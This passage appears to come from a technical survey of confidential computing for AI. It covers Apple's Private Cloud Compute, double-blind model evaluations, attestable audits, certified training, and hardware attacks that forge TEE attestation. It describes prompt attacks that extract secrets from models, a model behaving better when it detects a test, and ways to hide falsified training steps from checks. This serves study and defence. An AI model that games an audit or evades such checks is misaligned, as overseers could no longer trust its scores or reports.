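If N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and the phone chooses m = 5 and r = 2, it calculates 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends 7, the remainder when 40 is divided by 33. The signer calculates 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28, and the phone divides this by 2 to get 14. Later the phone presents the token 5 with the signature 14, and the service confirms that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. The signer has seen only 7 and 28, so it can't tell which phone it gave this credential to. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.

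#### Leaving nothing on the server

Apple's own servers have further safeguards in case the software fails to delete something. They regularly recycle the memory that handles user data. They also encrypt their storage with random keys that they discard at every restart, so nobody can read old files afterwards.

The servers have no remote login and no general logging. They can send out only predefined log entries and performance figures that Apple has reviewed. These limits make faults harder to investigate, as in the bank's data centre.

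#### Keeping an attacker from choosing a victim

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might still break into a server. It therefore tries to prevent the attacker from steering a particular person's requests to that server, a defence it calls target diffusion. The load balancer can't identify who sent a request, so it can't direct a chosen victim's requests to a particular server.

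Suppose PCC had 1,000 servers and each phone encrypted its prompt for five of them, chosen at random. One compromised server could then decrypt about 0.5% of all requests, from people the attacker didn't choose. But if someone sent 500 requests, there would be a 92% chance that the server could decrypt at least one (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92). The attacker wouldn't know who had sent it unless the prompt contained identifying information, such as an email signature.

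The defence also depends on the relay being independent. The relay operator knows the phone's address, and the load balancer's operator knows which servers the phone received. Anyone who controlled both the relay and the load balancer could direct a chosen user to a compromised server.

### Why the log has to be public

Five hospitals can hire an expert to read their training code, but millions of phone owners can't each inspect Apple's software. A phone can compare a server's measurement with a list of approved ones, but if Apple sent that list privately, it could approve a special version of the server software for one person's phone without anyone else knowing.

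A phone sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple therefore can't run software that spies on one user without listing it where researchers can see it. One researcher's report of a flaw can lead to a fix for everybody. Google's system for phone keyboards uses a public log for the same reason.

The log is append-only, so Apple can add releases but can't remove or change old ones without detection. Logs of this kind usually rely on a tree of hashes, like the one Citadel++ uses to check its container images. With such a tree, about ten hashes are enough to prove that a release is in a log of 1,000 entries. Researchers also need to confirm that everyone sees the same log, since Apple could otherwise show a different one to a particular phone.

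A new measurement appears in the log immediately, but the software behind it may not be public yet. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the related software updates come out earlier. A harmful release could therefore handle requests for up to three months before outsiders could examine it. The log would preserve the evidence, which is a strong deterrent for a company with a reputation to lose, but users' data could already have leaked.

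Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a flaw. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation can't rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors in the approved software, and that transparency, which gives other people a chance to find these problems, doesn't ensure security either.

### What changes when Google owns the machines

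Apple already relied on other companies for some of its buildings. Ernst & Young's (2026) audit of how Apple prepares PCC servers names Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC as providers of physical security. But the servers inside were Apple's own. Apple took high-resolution images of the servers' components at the factory, sealed the servers with a tamper switch and inspected them again on arrival. Apple's chips also ensured that only software Apple had signed could run.

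Apple's software runs on Google's servers in a confidential virtual machine, on an Intel processor with TDX connected to NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. Google's host software runs underneath the virtual machine. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that Google's Titan chip checks the hardware and the start-up process. Apple now has to consider an insider at Google who watches the virtual machine from outside, a tampered-with server, and a flaw in another company's chip.

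Apple's most unusual measure is to include the host's firmware and operating system in the trusted computing base, because this software can observe side channels even though a confidential virtual machine normally shuts it out. Apple applies the same rules to this software as to its own code, so it must be open to inspection and give nobody privileged access. If an insider installed a program to monitor side channels, the host's measurement should change and phones should refuse to send data.

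Apple and Google built an open-source host system for this purpose. Researchers now have much more software to examine, and a flaw in the host may now matter even if the virtual machine is sound. These drawbacks seem reasonable to accept, because the host could observe side channels whether or not anyone inspected it.

To guard against doctored hardware, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in PCC. An attacker who extracted the keys from another genuine Intel server couldn't simply use that server, because it wouldn't be in the ledger. The ledger can't show whether anyone has opened a listed machine since it was registered, so Apple still depends on Google's physical security.

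For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors. Someone who stole one vendor's signing key would still need the other's. Apple doesn't name the vendor pairs in its announcement. If Google's Titan chip is one of the two, protection against Google itself depends entirely on the other vendor.

Apple also divides the software to limit the damage from a malicious request. A separate process reads incoming network data, and the shared software that runs the model restarts frequently. Apple keeps the keys in another confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. Google can't replace any of this software unnoticed, because Apple's devices trust only versions that Apple has approved.

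At a conference in June, Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, presented a four-level scale for the security of cloud AI, which Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) summarises:

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0 | Mainly company policy |
| 1 | An isolated system with measured software and tamper-resistant logs |
| 2 | Also public verification, anonymous access and protection against targeting |
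| 3 | Also defences against advanced side channels and doctored hardware, with less trust in the cloud provider |

Krstić argued that confidential computing isn't enough by itself. The scale suits Apple's design, but it shows how much an ordinary confidential virtual machine leaves out. Most services in the earlier sections have no equivalent of level 2, although two companies that know each other have less need for anonymity.

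Apple did not have all the protections in place at launch and said it would phase them in during a preview over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed which Google regions were involved or how much capacity Apple had reserved.

### What outside researchers can check

For the version on Apple's own chips, researchers can download every release and compare it with the log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual PCC server that runs on a Mac, where researchers can start a release, send it requests and modify its code. Apple has also published the source code of some important parts, including the program on the phone that checks attestation and the filter that controls which log entries may leave a server.

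For the rest, researchers have to work from compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code. But they can find out what is running without reproducing a build, because they can compare the measurement directly with the published program.

Apple offers rewards for serious flaws:

| Finding | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Running any chosen code with full permissions through a remote attack | $1,000,000 |
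| Reading a user's request outside the protected area through a remote attack | $250,000 |
| The same from a privileged position in the network | $150,000 |
| Running code that attestation doesn't cover | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure through a configuration error | $50,000 |

A virtual server can't show whether the physical chips are sound or whether staff handled them properly. Ernst & Young's audit partly addresses this. The auditors concluded that Apple's controls over server preparation were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. However, that period ended before the move to Google, the auditors didn't examine security at the rented buildings, and they state that the general public may not rely on their report.

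The virtual server also runs demonstration models, so it can't confirm how the production models behave.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) called the conventional security design "excellent", but based this only on Apple's description and warned that a proper review would depend on how much code Apple released. Outside researchers don't appear to have published any findings on the Google version. Apple has promised them its compiled programs, research tools and access to live servers in a special research mode, along with an updated security guide later in 2026. Access to live servers would be an improvement because a simulation on a Mac can't reproduce Google's hardware.

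### When a provider only promises not to keep prompts

Many AI services offer customers a contract instead of technical proof. HD Moore's team at the security company Dragos tested such promises by planting bait in two million prompts. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports that the team found three breached providers, stolen prompts and providers that ignored requests for "zero data retention". This setting is supposed to stop a provider from routinely storing prompts and answers after processing them.

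The bait included passwords and login keys that existed nowhere else. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the keys led to an empty Amazon cloud account. When someone tried to use a key, the team could tell which prompt it came from.

The tests ran from July to November 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, writes that none of the three breached providers knew about the intruders until Dragos contacted them, although the earliest break-in was in mid-July. Middlemen also read prompts and passed them to companies that should not have received them. There may have been more leaks, because the bait exposes only readers who try to use it.

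OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to many providers, responded within days. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the access points for particular models. Some lost the label only as a precaution. OpenRouter is now adapting the bait test for regular use.

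A contract lets the customer sue for damages, but it can't stop an intruder, and the customer may never learn of the breach. Apple's design would make each of these leaks harder. An intruder on the host would find encrypted data, and a middleman couldn't read a prompt that the phone had encrypted for an attested server. A provider that wanted to store prompts would have to run different software, and the phone would reject that software unless it was in the log.

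A provider that offers TEEs isn't necessarily safe. OpenRouter lists incident notices for three providers, including Phala, which specialises in TEE-based hosting. OpenRouter doesn't give a cause for Phala's incident, which may not have involved protected machines. A TEE protects only the prompts sent to it, and customers can be sure their prompts are going to one only if their own software checks the attestation before sending anything.

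### Cohere's Model Vault

Businesses can buy similar protection. In September 2026, the Canadian AI developer Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer its own installation of a Cohere model. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports Cohere's claim that neither it nor the cloud provider can see the customer's data. Cohere owns the model and operates the service, so it is blocking its own access to the data, as Apple does.

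| | Private Cloud Compute at Google | Model Vault |
|---|---|---|
| Data owners | Millions of individual users | One company per installation |
| Parties shut out of the data | Apple and Google | Cohere and the cloud provider |
| Software open to inspection | Compiled programs promised for every release, and an open-source host system | The full software for running the model, once Cohere publishes it |
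| Protection against targeting | Requests go to servers that an attacker can't choose | Separate machines, but an attacker may know whose they are |

A separate installation keeps other customers' software and requests away from a company's data. But an insider at the cloud provider who wanted one bank's prompts might be able to find out which machines to attack. Apple's design tries to hide this, so Model Vault depends more than Apple's design does on each machine's resistance to attack.

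Cohere plans to make its software open source so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log, export or leak data. Publishing the code needn't expose the weights, which the software can load separately in encrypted form. Source code would be easier to review than Apple's compiled programs, but auditors would also have to reproduce the build to confirm that Cohere runs the code it has published. Until Cohere releases the code, customers have to trust its account of what the software does with their prompts.

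## A secret model is tested on secret questions

Apple and Cohere offer evidence about how they handle prompts, but not about how safely their models behave. Independent evaluators can test this, for instance by asking a model for help with a crime and counting how often it refuses. The evaluator is then the data owner, and its questions lose their value once the developer has them. If the questions end up in the training data, even by accident, the model may score well only because it has memorised the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and others that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 language models.

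The developer could give the evaluator its weights instead, but few developers will share their most valuable asset. Evaluators therefore usually send their questions to the developer's online service and rely on the developer's promise not to keep them. A TEE can hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. The public also wants proof that the published score belongs to the model people use, which is harder to provide.

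### Two pilots with OpenMined's software

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried out such a test with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how the two sides used OpenMined's PySyft software and an H100 GPU in a TEE on Microsoft's cloud. The small public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's questions. The test went as follows:

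1. Each side provides a mock version of its asset, with the right format but invented contents.
2. A researcher writes the test program using the mock versions and submits it with rules for its inputs, outputs and use.
3. Both sides read the program, check the TEE's attestation and sign their approval.
4. The real model and questions travel to the TEE over encrypted connections, and the TEE runs the program.
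5. The TEE sends the result to the agreed recipient, deletes everything else and shuts down.

This took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so the process mainly took up people's time. A full benchmark on a large model would need far more computing.

The attestation showed both organisations that genuine hardware was running the software they had approved. It was meant for them, not the public. Only the researcher who started the test received the result. The institute could see the model's complete design, which a developer would normally want to hide.

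OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 pilot missed its main goal because both assets were public. A second pilot used secret ones. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google had let outsiders test a Gemini model in this pilot. The evaluation institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. Only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers, and its staff graded them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

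The newer protocol also lets each side hide parts of its code. A tool confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, such as matrix addition, and that none of these functions can use the network. Ryoan applies a similar idea to machine code.

Google's code did not fit this scheme, and rewriting the model to use only open-source functions would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore accepted the set-up without being able to inspect everything. Outsiders also can't reproduce the individual builds of the operating system that Google supplies for its TEEs, and Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

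These gaps matter because Google both owned the model and hosted the pilot. Trask and colleagues argue that a TEE is trustworthy if the cloud provider and the chip maker are unlikely to collude against the customer. Here the cloud provider was the company that AVERI wanted to keep its questions from. The pilot protected the questions well against accidental leaks into training data, but much less well against a determined effort by Google to get them. A different host and an independent verifier would help a lot.

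The paper cites an NVIDIA estimate that the overhead is under 5%. The measurements in the section on the bank's data centre range from under 1% to 63%, so an evaluator should expect the overhead to depend on the software. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) noted that such tests had only covered a small language model and needed significant efficiency gains before they would suit frontier models. The Gemini test was a clear advance, but it ran on a single GPU, and the largest models need many.

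### A score that anyone can check

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a protocol that also produces evidence for the public. The protocol has three stages, and each runs in a fresh TEE.

| Stage | What goes in | What the TEE does | What it signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation (optional) | The developer's encrypted model | Compresses the model by storing each weight with fewer bits | Hashes of the original and compressed models |
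| Audit | The encrypted model, and the auditor's encrypted test program and questions | Runs the test in a sandbox and releases one overall score | Hashes of the model and the test, with the score |
| Use | The developer's encrypted model and a user's encrypted prompt | Checks the model's hash against the audit, then answers | The model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the score |

The signed audit result goes into a public log. It proves that a model with a particular hash achieved the stated score on a test with a particular hash, and that known software ran the test. The public can't read the questions to judge whether they are any good, so the auditor has to agree on the test with a regulator beforehand.

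The paper's pseudocode for the audit stage appears to contain a mistake. It signs only the two hashes and publishes the score separately, although according to the text the signature covers all three. If a developer followed the pseudocode literally, someone could publish a genuine attestation next to a false score.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per weight, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines without a GPU. The team tested it on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (news summaries) and ToxicChat (real user messages to a chatbot, about 2% of which are attempts to get around its safeguards).

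| | Nitro enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Ordinary GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference (highest is 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this seems to be the ratio for the processor without an enclave. At the paper's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Nearly all of the slowdown comes from not using a GPU, since the enclave was only 10% slower than the same number of unprotected cores. The team expects a version with a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times.

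The lower MMLU score comes mainly from compression and a shorter input limit, not from the enclave. This exposes a weakness in the preparation stage, which is meant to let a developer audit the compressed model and then serve the original. The signature proves that the compressed model was made from the original, but it doesn't prove that the two behave alike.

### Linking the score to the model in use

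A developer with a valid certificate could still serve a different model after the audit ends. Users see only text, which looks much the same whether it comes from the audited model or a cheaper one. OpenMined's protocol ends once the score is produced, so it can't rule out this substitution.

The third stage of Attestable Audits connects the audit to the public service by running that service in a TEE too. The TEE starts only if the hash of the loaded model matches that of the audited one. The user's software attests the TEE before sending a prompt and can verify the signature on every answer. As in the private adapter service, this works only if the attestation report is tied to the user's connection. Speed is again a problem, because each session starts in a fresh enclave and copying the model into it takes up to two minutes.

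A matching hash also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because a model's behaviour depends on the hidden instructions that a provider adds to each prompt, on filters, and on settings such as how randomly the model picks its words. The audit and the service should use the same instructions, filters and settings, and the signed hashes should cover them. Even then, a model that can detect a test may behave better during the audit than afterwards.

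If a developer won't serve its model from a TEE, outsiders have only indirect ways to check whether the model has changed. One is fingerprinting, which tries to detect changes from the model's answers alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes fingerprinting as promising for detecting significant changes to the weights but says its limits need more rigorous study.

### When the answer gives away the secret

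A TEE hides the computation, but the output can still reveal secrets to whoever reads it. If a developer received its model's answers in a secret test, a reply such as "I can't help you forge a passport" would reveal the question. A single overall score reveals far less. Full answers also put the model at risk, because an evaluator who collects thousands of them could use them to train a copy.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting the output in advance. Its example is a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They give both figures to a language model in a protected environment, and it may output only "first" or "second". The environment must also retain no data after each run, and everyone has to agree on the model, the prompt and the limits on inputs.

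If a run has only two permitted outputs, it can reveal at most one bit. But a millionaire who can repeat the comparison with invented figures can halve the range of the other's possible wealth with each run. If the wealth is a 32-bit number, 32 runs are enough to find it. The parties therefore have to limit the number of runs as well as the outputs.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, because the guarantees depend on the model following its instructions correctly. They also write that full attestation in practice requires open models and open-source software. A secret model can still have a hash, as in Attestable Audits, but outsiders can't examine the model that the hash identifies.

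#### Training a model to keep secrets

Many useful answers can't be chosen from a short list. A hospital might let an outside doctor ask free-form questions about a patient's file without revealing the patient's identity. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) presents a system for such cases, built on Intel TDX and an H100. The data owner marks the sensitive items in advance, and the system tries to keep them out of every answer.

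It begins with adversarial training. An attacker inside the training program makes small changes δ to the model's internal values h to make it reveal a secret, and the model learns to resist. In simplified form, training looks for weights θ that minimise

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [−log(1 − P(secret | h + δ))] + β × KL(θ, θ₀).

Here ε limits the size of the changes and has nothing to do with differential privacy. The first term grows with the probability that the model reveals the secret, from about 0.01 at 1% to about 2.3 at 90%. The KL term measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the original model θ₀, and β sets the term's weight. Without the KL term, training could prevent the model from revealing secrets by making its answers useless.

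A separate language model, the monitor, then reads each answer. If it finds a leak, another model, the paraphraser, rewrites the answer without the sensitive parts.

Duddu and He tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on three tasks: answering questions about a private document, finding the items that several private lists share, and searching a private database. "Optimised" attacks use prompts that a program has tuned to extract the secrets. "Indirect" attacks ask the model to describe the secrets or spell them out. The table shows the share of answers that leaked something, as a range across the three models.

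| Task and attack | Unprotected model | After adversarial training | With monitor and paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document, optimised | 59–100% | 12–21% | 1–3% |
| Document, indirect | 49–66% | 19–34% | 2–5% |
| Lists, optimised | 49–100% | 9–13% | 2–4% |
| Lists, indirect | 15–64% | 10–14% | 3–4% |
| Database, optimised | 80–100% | 4–23% | 0–3% |
| Database, indirect | 67–100% | 13–89% | 1–5% |

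The first column shows that a TEE helps little when prompts can make the model inside it reveal its inputs. Adversarial training alone isn't reliable either. For one model, it raised leakage under indirect attacks on the database from 67% to 89%, and only the monitor and paraphraser reduced the leakage.

Duddu and He call the remaining leakage negligible, which seems too optimistic for medical records. If each attempt succeeded independently with a probability of 3%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The true rates may also be higher, because the judge that counted paraphrased leaks was Qwen3-8B, the same model that served as monitor and paraphraser, so it may miss the same leaks. A plain search for the secret words, which doesn't have this problem, also found leaks in up to 5% of answers.

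The protection reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points. The protected models performed about as well as the originals on the three tasks, except that one became clearly worse at comparing lists. The delay is a bigger drawback. A document question takes 2 to 3 seconds without the extra checks. The monitor adds 8.6 seconds, and the paraphraser adds another 29.4 seconds when the monitor finds a leak.

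Longer answers take longer to generate, so response time can reveal an answer's length. The system therefore always generates the same number of tokens and discards the padding. However, the paraphraser runs only when the monitor has found a leak, which adds half a minute. The host could probably infer from this delay that a leak had been found, unless the service made every answer take the same time.

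To search a database, the system reads every record in a fixed order, so the host can't see which ones are relevant. An observer who guessed from the records accessed was right 5% of the time, compared with 63% for an ordinary search. But at roughly two seconds per record, searching 100,000 records would take more than two days.

The system signs hashes of the model, the inputs, the answer and the monitor's verdict. This added less than 0.2% to the running time. An auditor can use the signatures to confirm that the monitor checked an answer, though not that its verdict was right.

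### Certified training on an unprotected GPU

A regulator may also want proof of how a company trained its model, for example that it added the noise that differential privacy requires. Running the whole job in a TEE would provide this proof, but many GPUs in use can't be part of one. Two designs from 2026 leave the training on ordinary GPUs and use a TEE on the CPU to recheck a random sample of the work.

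If the TEE checks each training step with a probability of 1%, a company that falsifies one step has a 99% chance of going undetected. If it falsifies 300 steps, the chance that none are detected is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Random checking works only if the company has to commit to each result before it can know whether that step will be checked.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* checks each step with a probability of 10%. The GPU computes the clipped gradients and sends their average to the TEE. The TEE waits until it has received the average before deciding, by a secret random draw, whether to recalculate the gradients. If the whole run succeeds, the TEE releases the model with a certificate.

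*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different case, in which a customer pays a provider to fine-tune the provider's secret model on the customer's data. The customer wants to check that the provider did the work as agreed. The provider divides the job into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps. It stores the values that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer picks some blocks, and a TEE at the provider recalculates them. The customer learns only whether the results match the stored values, so the weights stay secret.

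Here the customer checks a fixed number of blocks. If n of N blocks are checked and k are false, all the false ones escape with a probability of

(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with n factors in total.

| Checks | Falsified | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Each step with a probability of 10% | 1 step | 90% |
| Each step with a probability of 10% | 10 steps | 35% |
| Each step with a probability of 10% | 50 steps | 0.5% |
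| 10 of 1,000 blocks | 100 blocks | 35% |
| 10 of 1,000 blocks | 300 blocks | 3% |

#### What a few false steps can do

Random checks catch frequent cheating but usually miss a single false step. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* tested whether a company could gain much from up to 50 false steps that steered the model towards one trained without noise. The gain was less than one percentage point on five of six tasks and about 2.3 points on the sixth. The false steps did not improve the results of two standard attacks for detecting whether a record was in the training data.

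The worst case is far less reassuring. If M of T steps are false and the dataset has N records, the paper estimates that the privacy limit ε can grow by a factor of about

√(1 + (M/T) × (4N² − 1)).

With 50,000 records and 5,000 steps, a single false step designed to expose one person could multiply ε by about 1,400. The team argues that a company has no reason to do this, because it wouldn't make the model more accurate. That is plausible, especially since the company already has the records, but the argument depends on motive and would not cover an employee who wanted to smuggle somebody's data out in a published model.

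A company could also hide many small changes among rounding differences. GPUs and ordinary processors round numbers slightly differently, so the TEE has to accept small discrepancies. It therefore adds up the discrepancies it finds and stops the training when the total exceeds a limit. Jin and colleagues, who also allow for rounding, found that this works for training in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, but leaves a gap that an attacker can exploit when answers are calculated in that format. Reliable checks of answers need 32-bit numbers, which take more memory and computing power.

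In Jin and colleagues' design, a provider that wants to insert a few harmful changes should concentrate them in as few blocks as possible. The customer can respond by deliberately choosing which blocks to check, such as the first layers at every step to see whether the provider swapped the training data. Choosing after training has finished is safest, because earlier checks may reveal a pattern.

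#### The overhead, and who can still read the data

Both designs are much faster than training inside a processor's TEE. For language models, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* reports an overhead of 4.4–14.9%, while training entirely in the TEE took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as on the GPU. Jin and colleagues measured an overhead of 11–36% for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. Their method needs 131 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. Rechecking one block took 21 to 122 seconds, which is sometimes longer than the GPUs needed to train on all 2,048 examples. But the customer needs only a few checks, and they can run in parallel on other machines.

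Jin and colleagues' method can also verify individual answers. The provider records the values passing between blocks of layers, and the customer can later have a TEE confirm that the fine-tuned model produced the answer. In principle, the method could link an audit score to a model served on ordinary GPUs, if the audit certificate and the provider used the same hash of the weights. The evidence would be weaker than in Attestable Audits, because users would learn about a substitution only afterwards and only if somebody checked.

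Both designs protect the integrity of the training but don't hide the training data from the GPU's owner. An evaluator with secret questions would gain nothing from them, because the provider could read the questions. The designs suit a company that already holds the data lawfully and has to prove to a customer or regulator what it did with that data.

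## The host opens the server: physical attacks on the hardware

All the earlier designs distrust the software that the host runs underneath a TEE, but the host also has physical access to the machine. A technician can open the case and monitor the connection between the processor and its memory modules, which carries everything a protected program stores outside the processor. The processor encrypts this data before sending it, so what the technician learns depends on how good that encryption is.

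For years, recording traffic on the memory bus looked like an attack for well-funded laboratories. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded the memory addresses, which travel unencrypted, and worked out a program's access patterns from them (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). Oblivious code would have hidden those patterns. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues cite a price of around $170,000 for such equipment, but they built their own from second-hand parts for less than $1,000 and used it to recover far more than access patterns.

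### Three attacks in the autumn of 2025

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published a third, Battering RAM. All three place a small circuit board called an interposer between the processor and a memory module. In WireTap and TEE.fail, the board only observes the traffic between them. The Battering RAM board can also interfere with it. The team says its board behaves normally at first and later silently redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

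| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Processors | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation, and AMD servers | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 |
| TEEs | SGX | SGX and SEV-SNP | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |
| Equipment | Second-hand electronics | Less than €50 | Less than $1,000 |
| What the team obtained | The key that signs SGX attestation reports | Read and write access to SGX memory, and sensitive data from AMD servers | The key behind SGX and TDX attestation, and signing keys from a program in an AMD confidential virtual machine |

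The Intel generations come from Intel's 2025 security announcement *TEE.fail*. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the WireTap key takes 45 minutes.

TEE.fail requires kernel access as well as an interposer. Chuang and colleagues changed the operating system's kernel so that the data they wanted passed through the one memory module they could watch. An outsider would have to break into the building and the operating system, both of which the host already controls.

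### Equal data, equal ciphertext

The three attacks share a cause, which is that server processors encrypt memory deterministically. In simplified form, the processor calculates

c = E(k, a, m),

where k is the key, a the memory address, m the data and c the encrypted result. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the technician sees the same c twice.

Suppose a program writes each patient's result to the same place in memory, as 1 if the medicine caused a side effect and 0 if it didn't. The technician sees four encrypted values, which begin with 7F, 7F, C2 and 7F. Side effects are rare, so C2 probably stands for 1, which would mean the third patient had a side effect. If the technician can also submit an invented patient with a known result, they can find out which encrypted value stands for 1.

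This works only for data with few possible values. The processor encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and 16 bytes of model weights are practically unique, so the dictionary wouldn't decrypt a model directly. But it can reveal cryptographic keys. A program that signs a message typically looks up numbers in a small table, and the bits of its secret key determine which ones. By matching the encrypted number to an entry in the encrypted table, the technician learns a few bits of the key at a time. Careful programmers write such code so that its timing and memory addresses reveal nothing, but this doesn't help if the values themselves are recognisable. With the right key, the technician can decrypt the model.

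The processor also doesn't check that the encrypted data it reads from memory are the latest version. An attacker who can interfere with memory, as in Battering RAM, can restore an old value. In principle, this could reset a program's record of how much of a privacy budget it has used. MammothDP and Google's system for phone keyboards guard against a host that restores old saved states, but they rely on the hardware to protect the program's working memory.

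The version of SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness because its encryption changed with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor*. Chuang and colleagues explain that the simpler method on servers raised the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. A model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so running it in a TEE on current servers depends on the weaker encryption.

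A fix will require new processors. Intel told the TEE.fail team that it can't change the encryption engine with a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after sale.

### A false TEE that passes every check

If the technician steals one patient's result, the damage ends there. A stolen attestation key lets the technician invent TEEs that don't exist.

On Intel machines, one enclave signs the attestation reports. A second enclave certifies the first one's key, using a key that Intel has certified for that particular processor. Chuang and colleagues extracted this Intel-certified key from a fully updated machine. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked on any computer, even one with no protection.

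Such a report would meet all four conditions that Li, Ma and Yan's private adapter service requires before either party releases a secret.

| Condition | Why the forged report passes |
|---|---|
| The signature traces back to Intel | Intel really did certify the stolen key |
| The processor has all current updates | The machine the key came from was up to date |
| The report shows only approved software | The attacker copies in the expected measurements |
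| The report belongs to this connection | The attacker inserts the public key of its own connection |

The team tested this on dstack, a toolkit from the hosting company Phala for running applications in Intel TDX, and broke its guarantees for every application that relies on it. One of their two examples was a web interface for a language model. The team also presented an NVIDIA attestation report from a different computer as its own, so the model appeared to run on a confidential GPU while the work ran without any TEE. This worked because the software in the confidential virtual machine, which normally checks that the report comes from the attached GPU, was fake. The GPU's own protection was intact.

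AMD's design is more resistant to this theft. *TEE Anchor* notes that SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them, and does not list AMD among such designs. On AMD's Zen 5, Chuang and colleagues took an application's signing keys rather than attestation keys. However, Wilke describes an earlier attack that forged AMD attestation reports after brief physical access to the memory modules. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on that attack in 2024, says Intel and AMD have since released software fixes for it.

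### What the hospital, the drug company and an auditor lose

Suppose the hospital and the drug company train their side-effect model on a rented Intel server, and an auditor wants proof that the training met a privacy limit of ε = 3. All three rely on the attestation report. A technician at the hosting firm has extracted the key from one server and answers all their connections from an ordinary computer.

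The hospital sees the measurement it approved and releases the key to its records. The technician can then read every record. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it limits only what the finished model reveals.

The drug company loses its weights and secret training code in the same way. If the technician then runs the agreed program on the agreed data, both parties receive the correct model and have no reason to suspect anything.

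The auditor receives a certificate with the right hashes and the right ε, but the training may have added no noise. The drug company has a motive to arrange this with the technician, because noise usually makes a model less accurate. The auditor could check whether the model repeats training records, but a model that passes that test may still leak in ways the test doesn't cover.

If the theft is discovered, the hospital and the drug company can't get their secrets back. The auditor can withdraw the certificate and ask for a new training run elsewhere, but every earlier certificate that depended on the same key is also in doubt, because nobody can tell a forged signature from a genuine one.

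Key services increase the damage from an attack. In Citadel++ and SeSeMI, a key service checks the servers on behalf of all the parties, so an attacker could obtain everyone's keys for a job with a single forged report. The key service may also be vulnerable. Chuang and colleagues attacked Secret, a blockchain whose computers all share one master key inside SGX enclaves. They extracted another key from one computer's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without forging any attestation. A key service that copied one master key to many machines would have the same weakness.

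### The vendors' reply

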